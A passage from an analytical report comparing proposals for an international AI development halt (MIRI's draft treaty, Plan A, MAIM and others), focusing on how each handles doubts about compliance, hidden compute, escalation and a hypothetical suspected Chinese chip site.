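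He also worries about the concessions that make Plan A attractive to China. If the deal broke down and nobody carried out MACD, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has today.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a looser kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from a cyberattack to a physical strike on a data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

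Mowshowitz calls MACD a version of MAIM, but under MACD both governments agree to the threat beforehand and have inspectors to supply evidence. Under MAIM, each government relies on its own intelligence and decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. This makes the fourth step in the chain easier, because a threatened state can respond without anyone's agreement, but it makes detecting a violation and judging the evidence harder.

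Longterm Wiki lists MIRI among the critics of MAIM, along with researchers at RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Their concerns include how well states can observe each other's projects, how clear the red lines are, and the risk of escalation. These problems make each other worse. A breakthrough in training methods might look like normal data center activity from outside. An "aggressive bid" for dominance could mean a huge training run, automated research or only the construction of many new buildings, and a state that doesn't know which of these crosses the line can't be sure of avoiding it. If a rival then bombed a data center on its territory, the state might well see the strike as unprovoked.

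The critics also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, based on a forecast of what a rival's AI will soon be able to do.

Supporters answer that MAIM describes how rival states would behave anyway, and that it could provide a basis for cooperation and verification. MIRI's draft also ultimately relies on the threat of force, but ties it to written limits on computing power. Those limits make the red line much clearer, although governments would still have to detect the violation.

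Sabotage also requires finding the target, and a few thousand chips in a bunker are much harder to find than a gigawatt data center. MAIM would therefore deter an open race for superintelligence better than it would deter secret cheating on a halt.

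## What each plan does when doubts about compliance remain

Inspectors would rarely be certain whether a country was cheating. They might have an informant's report that nobody could confirm, or data center records with small discrepancies. The plans give governments quite different instructions for that situation.

| | Doubt the authors concede | Their estimate | What triggers a response | Next step |
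|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | some chips will escape, and a state-backed project might succeed | 10,000 to 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents (one team member's guess) | "credible evidence" of a banned project, or declared chips that inspectors can't check | switch off the chips they can't check; for a banned project, more monitoring, then sanctions, sabotage or force |
| Plan A | China might cheat, and the deal might collapse | less than 10% for a successful covert project; about 48% for collapse or serious damage within ten years | one government concludes that the other has broken the deal | destroy the data centers built since the deal |
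| Oxford Martin report | governments can't verify every rule | no probability, but about five years of work before they can verify rules for data centers | a rule looks too hard to verify | choose rules that governments can check, and fund better equipment |

### How MIRI's draft escalates

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects another of a violation first tells it so. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the dispute continues and the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes.

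Some of the milder responses don't require anyone to identify a cheater. The treaty's technical body can make countries move their chips into fewer buildings, or have chips switched off if inspectors can't tell what the chips are being used for. It can also test legally trained models to see whether the compute limits are still low enough. In an emergency, the head of the body can lower the limits for 30 days. The team suggests that governments could ban AI chip production altogether if inspectors couldn't keep track of new chips.

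A challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, but Article XII lets any single party take protective actions, even bombing a building, if there is credible evidence of a banned project. "Credible evidence" is not among the twenty terms defined in Article II. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but because its decisions require consensus, either country could block a finding against itself.

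Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a country from defending itself, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. Outside emergencies, their text requires governments to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before attacking. An attacker must also publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. These limits are sensible, but inspections should be easier to start, because a mistaken inspection does far less harm than a mistaken airstrike.

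A government that no longer trusted the treaty could leave with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its chip-making equipment. This stops a country from joining, building up its chips and walking out with them. But an honest government worried about a rival's secret project would also lose its chips if it left lawfully, so it would probably stay and escalate the dispute, or break the treaty.

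In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a member of the treaty team uses the term "verification at gunpoint" for what frightened leaders might do if existing checks weren't good enough. They would spend billions of dollars on better checks, demand more invasive inspections, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that couldn't satisfy the leaders.

The threat would work best at declared sites, but an innocent government could open all of them and still fail to convince its rivals that it had no undeclared ones.

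### The shadow project

A halt also creates doubt about what a covert project could have achieved by now, because nobody is legally developing better AI. One proposed remedy is for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project, using only as many chips as they think a cheater might have.

The same team member has mixed feelings about this. Uncertainty about a covert project would keep growing over a halt of years or decades, so the shadow project resembles hiring people to attack a computer system to find its weaknesses. But if international supervision could make developing superintelligence safe, there would be little need for a halt. The team member thinks supervised development would still carry an unacceptable risk of losing control, and sometimes sees the proposal as asking "the good guys" to "chase a ghost off of a cliff". The post leaves the decision to the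 treaty's negotiators.

A shadow project's answer might also be very imprecise. By the simplified formula used earlier, with algorithms improving 1.4-fold a year, a project would need about 13 years to finish with 500,000 chips and about 24 years with 10,000. Both chip counts are within the team member's guess. If the authorities cautiously assumed the larger number but the real cheater had fewer chips, their own project would probably be the first to build something dangerous.

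MIRI's draft already includes a safer but weaker version. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models trained legally with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to learn how capable a model trained with a given amount of computing can now be. Since those training runs may use only approved methods, the authorities would learn little from the tests about what a cheater could do with newly invented ones. As a middle course, a small supervised team could look for more efficient methods and try them only on small models. That would help the authorities set the limits, but any methods the team discovered would be worth stealing.

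### Plan A's deadline

Plan A handles doubts about compliance mainly by limiting how long the deal has to hold. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan assumes that computing nobody can track will not become feasible for about ten years, and its authors hope for reliable lie detectors by then.

Governments can extend the pause past the deadline, however, if nobody has solved alignment. An extension would begin just as the ten-year margin was running out. In the cheating branch, the covert project catches up with legal AI in about 2043. Plan A may be able to last until 2040 without lie detectors, but a pause that continued to 2045 would probably need them.

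The plan puts the chance that a covert project succeeds at less than 10% and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader quoting this passage on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could benefit even from a failed covert project, because the deal would have slowed the United States. The objection is fair, since a low chance of success doesn't deter a government that loses little by failing. China's main risk would be getting caught, so the odds of detection and the severity of the response matter more than the project's chance of success.

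The response to a suspected violation is less clear. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that it has no procedure between suspecting a violation and destroying data centers. The AI Futures Project's own estimates make that gap look important. Friedman reports that it puts the chance of the deal collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years at roughly 48%, about five times its estimate for a successful covert project. Many of those collapses could begin with an accusation that neither government knew how to settle.

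### Plans B, C and D

*AI 2040* also sketches weaker plans that an American president might choose instead of the deal. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had used the same letters in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025):

- **Plan B.** The US government makes the American lead in AI a top security priority, and developers can spend one to three years on safety. There is no strong international agreement.
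- **Plan C.** The leading company spends its own lead on safety, which gives it a matter of months. The government does little.
- **Plan D.** The leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously, and a small group of its employees does what it can. In *AI 2040*, Plan D is a race to superintelligence.

None of these plans needs foreign inspectors, but Plans B and C depend on a good estimate of the lead. Suppose Washington believed it was 18 months ahead and gave up a year of that lead by slowing down. If China had a hidden project only eight months behind, China would end the year four months ahead. Under Plan B, intelligence agencies would have to find that project without any declarations or inspections. Under Plan C, a company would have to judge its rivals' progress with even less information. Plan D needs the least verification because nobody has promised to slow down.

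The United States couldn't easily fall back from Plan A to Plan B. Plan A deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, so after a few years the United States would have little lead left to use. Destroying the new data centers would return computing power to roughly its old level, but nobody could take back the published research. If the deal collapsed, the most likely result would be something like Plan D, with more competitors than before.

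In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed smaller first steps in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. That month it also moved its forecast for an intelligence explosion to 2027, two years before the deal in its scenario begins. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says companies might, for example, have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

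A limit on the share of computing power used for research can tolerate fairly crude checks. Suppose the limit is 20%, and auditors at a company with a million H100-equivalents overlook research using another 5% of its chips. The company would then use 25% of its computing power for research, which would weaken the rule without defeating it. Under a halt, the same error would let banned work continue on 50,000 H100-equivalents. But a limit on research computing would still allow AI to improve, and rules for American companies would not help find hidden sites in China.

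### Protection from the limits themselves

Limits on processing speed give two of the other plans some protection. A data center built to the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* and running at 40% of its peak speed would take about eight years to reach the plan's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* has the same training limit but allows ten times the speed, so the same training run would take nine and a half months. Inspectors who misjudged one legal site would therefore have much longer to correct the mistake under *A Narrow Path*.

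These margins don't apply to an undeclared site, because its owner can ignore the speed limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found no measures in *Keep the Future Human* or *Building the Pause Button* for locating such sites, so a government relying on either plan would need to add its own search. Otherwise it might never get evidence that it should act differently.

The chip production cap in *Building the Pause Button* would limit how many chips anyone could divert in future but would do nothing about a stockpile that already existed.

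### Choosing rules that governments can check

Harack and colleagues deal with doubts about compliance before anyone signs an agreement. They compare possible agreements by how well governments could verify them, and warn that verifying some kinds of AI activity will probably meet both technical and political barriers. Detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, are especially hard to verify because the devices can move and armies would have to let potential enemies inspect their weapons. Large data centers are a much better subject for an agreement, and governments could make more rules verifiable by funding research now.

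This approach avoids promises that nobody can check, but the rules that are easiest to verify may not be enough to prevent a disaster. Inspectors could count chips in large data centers far more easily than they could police research. If negotiators therefore dropped the research restrictions, continued research would reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs every year, and the agreement would cover less and less of the danger even though compliance could still be verified.

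### Which response suits which failure

The plans' responses fall into six kinds. None of them deals with hidden sites, falling compute needs and disguised workloads all at once.

| Response | Failure it helps with | What it leaves open or makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten inspection | disguised workloads, and larger hidden sites | very small sites; host countries have more secrets to lose |
| Lower the compute limit | falling compute needs | inspectors have to find smaller clusters |
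| Shorten the deal | falling compute needs, and hidden projects that are still slow | less time to make AI safe |
| Keep legal projects ahead | hidden sites | legal AI has to keep improving, and cheaters may copy its methods |
| Threaten force | hidden sites and disguised workloads that somebody has found | violations that nobody has found; a mistake could start a war |
| Retreat to a weaker deal | workloads or research that inspectors can't classify | some dangerous development becomes legal |

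Lowering the compute limit works only alongside a research ban. Scher and colleagues say the limit for unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. Halving the limit makes up for about seven and a half months of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year, or about six years if a research ban cuts progress to a tenth of that rate. Inspectors would have the same trouble finding the smaller clusters with or without the ban.

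Cutting the deal from ten years to five would lower the risk of failure and give a covert project less time, but it would also give safety researchers five fewer years. If Plan A's 48% risk of collapse or serious damage were spread evenly over the decade, a five-year deal would face a risk of about 28%. Kokotajlo isn't sure that even ten years would be enough for the safety research. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might be substantially less dangerous than a race but might also be too short.

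A halt is hard to combine with a permitted lead, because governments can stay ahead of a cheater only by allowing someone to develop more capable AI. This is why a halt leads people to consider a shadow project. Governments can threaten force under either policy, but rival governments have to believe the threats.

An extremely efficient algorithm could defeat all six responses. In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, one participant suggests restricting advanced AI research to people with security clearances, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's labs. Another asks what would happen if those researchers found a way to run superintelligence on very few chips. Both governments would know the method, and each could use it in secret. The deal would survive only if both refrained, knowing that the other might not. The first participant has no solution and puts the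 chance of human extinction within three years of such a discovery at 95%. That number is only a personal judgment, but the concern about stability is reasonable, and tighter inspection wouldn't resolve it.

### A suspected site with 50,000 chips

Suppose that in the third year of an agreement, an informant tells American intelligence about 50,000 H100-equivalents in a Chinese military complex. Thermal images are consistent with the report, and analysts think it is 60% likely to be true. At 40% of peak speed, a training run there could pass MIRI's limit in 14 hours and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 months.

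A project to build superintelligence would take longer. By the simplified formula, it would need about 19 years with 50,000 chips if algorithms improved 1.4-fold a year, and about seven years if they improved threefold. If the project started when the agreement did, it would have four to 16 years left, and American leaders wouldn't know where in that range the true figure lay.

**Under MIRI's draft**, Washington could first ask for an explanation, but that would give China five days to move the chips. The chips would fill 6,250 servers weighing about 800 tonnes in total, or roughly 40 lorry loads. It would be wiser to request a challenge inspection straight away, which the draft also allows. If China agreed, inspectors would get in within 24 hours, and officials could search any vehicles that left in the meantime.

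China could also veto the inspection. Suppose a guilty government would refuse 90% of the time, and an innocent one would refuse 40% of the time to protect its military secrets. A refusal would then raise the analysts' estimate of the probability of guilt from 60% to 77%. Many leaders would still hesitate to attack a nuclear power on that evidence.

The Executive Council would be deadlocked, and China has a veto on the UN Security Council too. The United States could impose sanctions on its own and could legally go further if it considered the evidence credible. Doing nothing would also be dangerous, because under a halt this site might be the most advanced AI project in the world.

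With at least four years available, Washington would probably do best to impose sanctions and keep looking for evidence. Even if its agencies had only a 10% chance each month of settling the question, they would probably settle it within a year. Washington could also propose a better voting rule for inspections at the treaty's first review conference, which is due after three years, but China would have to agree.

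Under Plan A, the same report would be less alarming. The plan's median estimate is that China could hide about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 30 times the number the informant describes. Legal projects would have far more computing power, and in year three governments could still raise the ceiling on legal AI to stay ahead.

The more important question would be whether China had other sites. Suppose American analysts thought it equally likely that China had one site of this size or 30, and each site had a 3% chance of being discovered each year. Over three years, the analysts would have about a 9% chance of finding exactly one site if China had only one, and about a 19% chance if it had 30. So if the informant was right, the discovery would raise the probability that China had 30 sites from 50% to about 68%.

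Plan A's strongest response, destroying China's new data centers, would invite retaliation and be far out of proportion to one suspected site. An American president would be more likely to ask for an inspection, repeat the offer of an amnesty and carry on. That response might be right for 50,000 chips, but it would show China that it could get away with small violations. Plan A's published research could also help the project. If the project's algorithms improved threefold a year, it could finish in about 2036, soon after legal AI had stopped at the level of human experts.

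Both plans include equipment that could support a more measured response. MIRI's draft allows for devices that can switch off declared chips remotely, and Plan A gives each government a kill switch for the other's new data centers. The two governments could agree in advance that if one refused an inspection, some of its declared chips, perhaps a tenth, would automatically switch off until inspectors got in. An innocent government could end the penalty by letting the inspectors in, and its chips would be undamaged.
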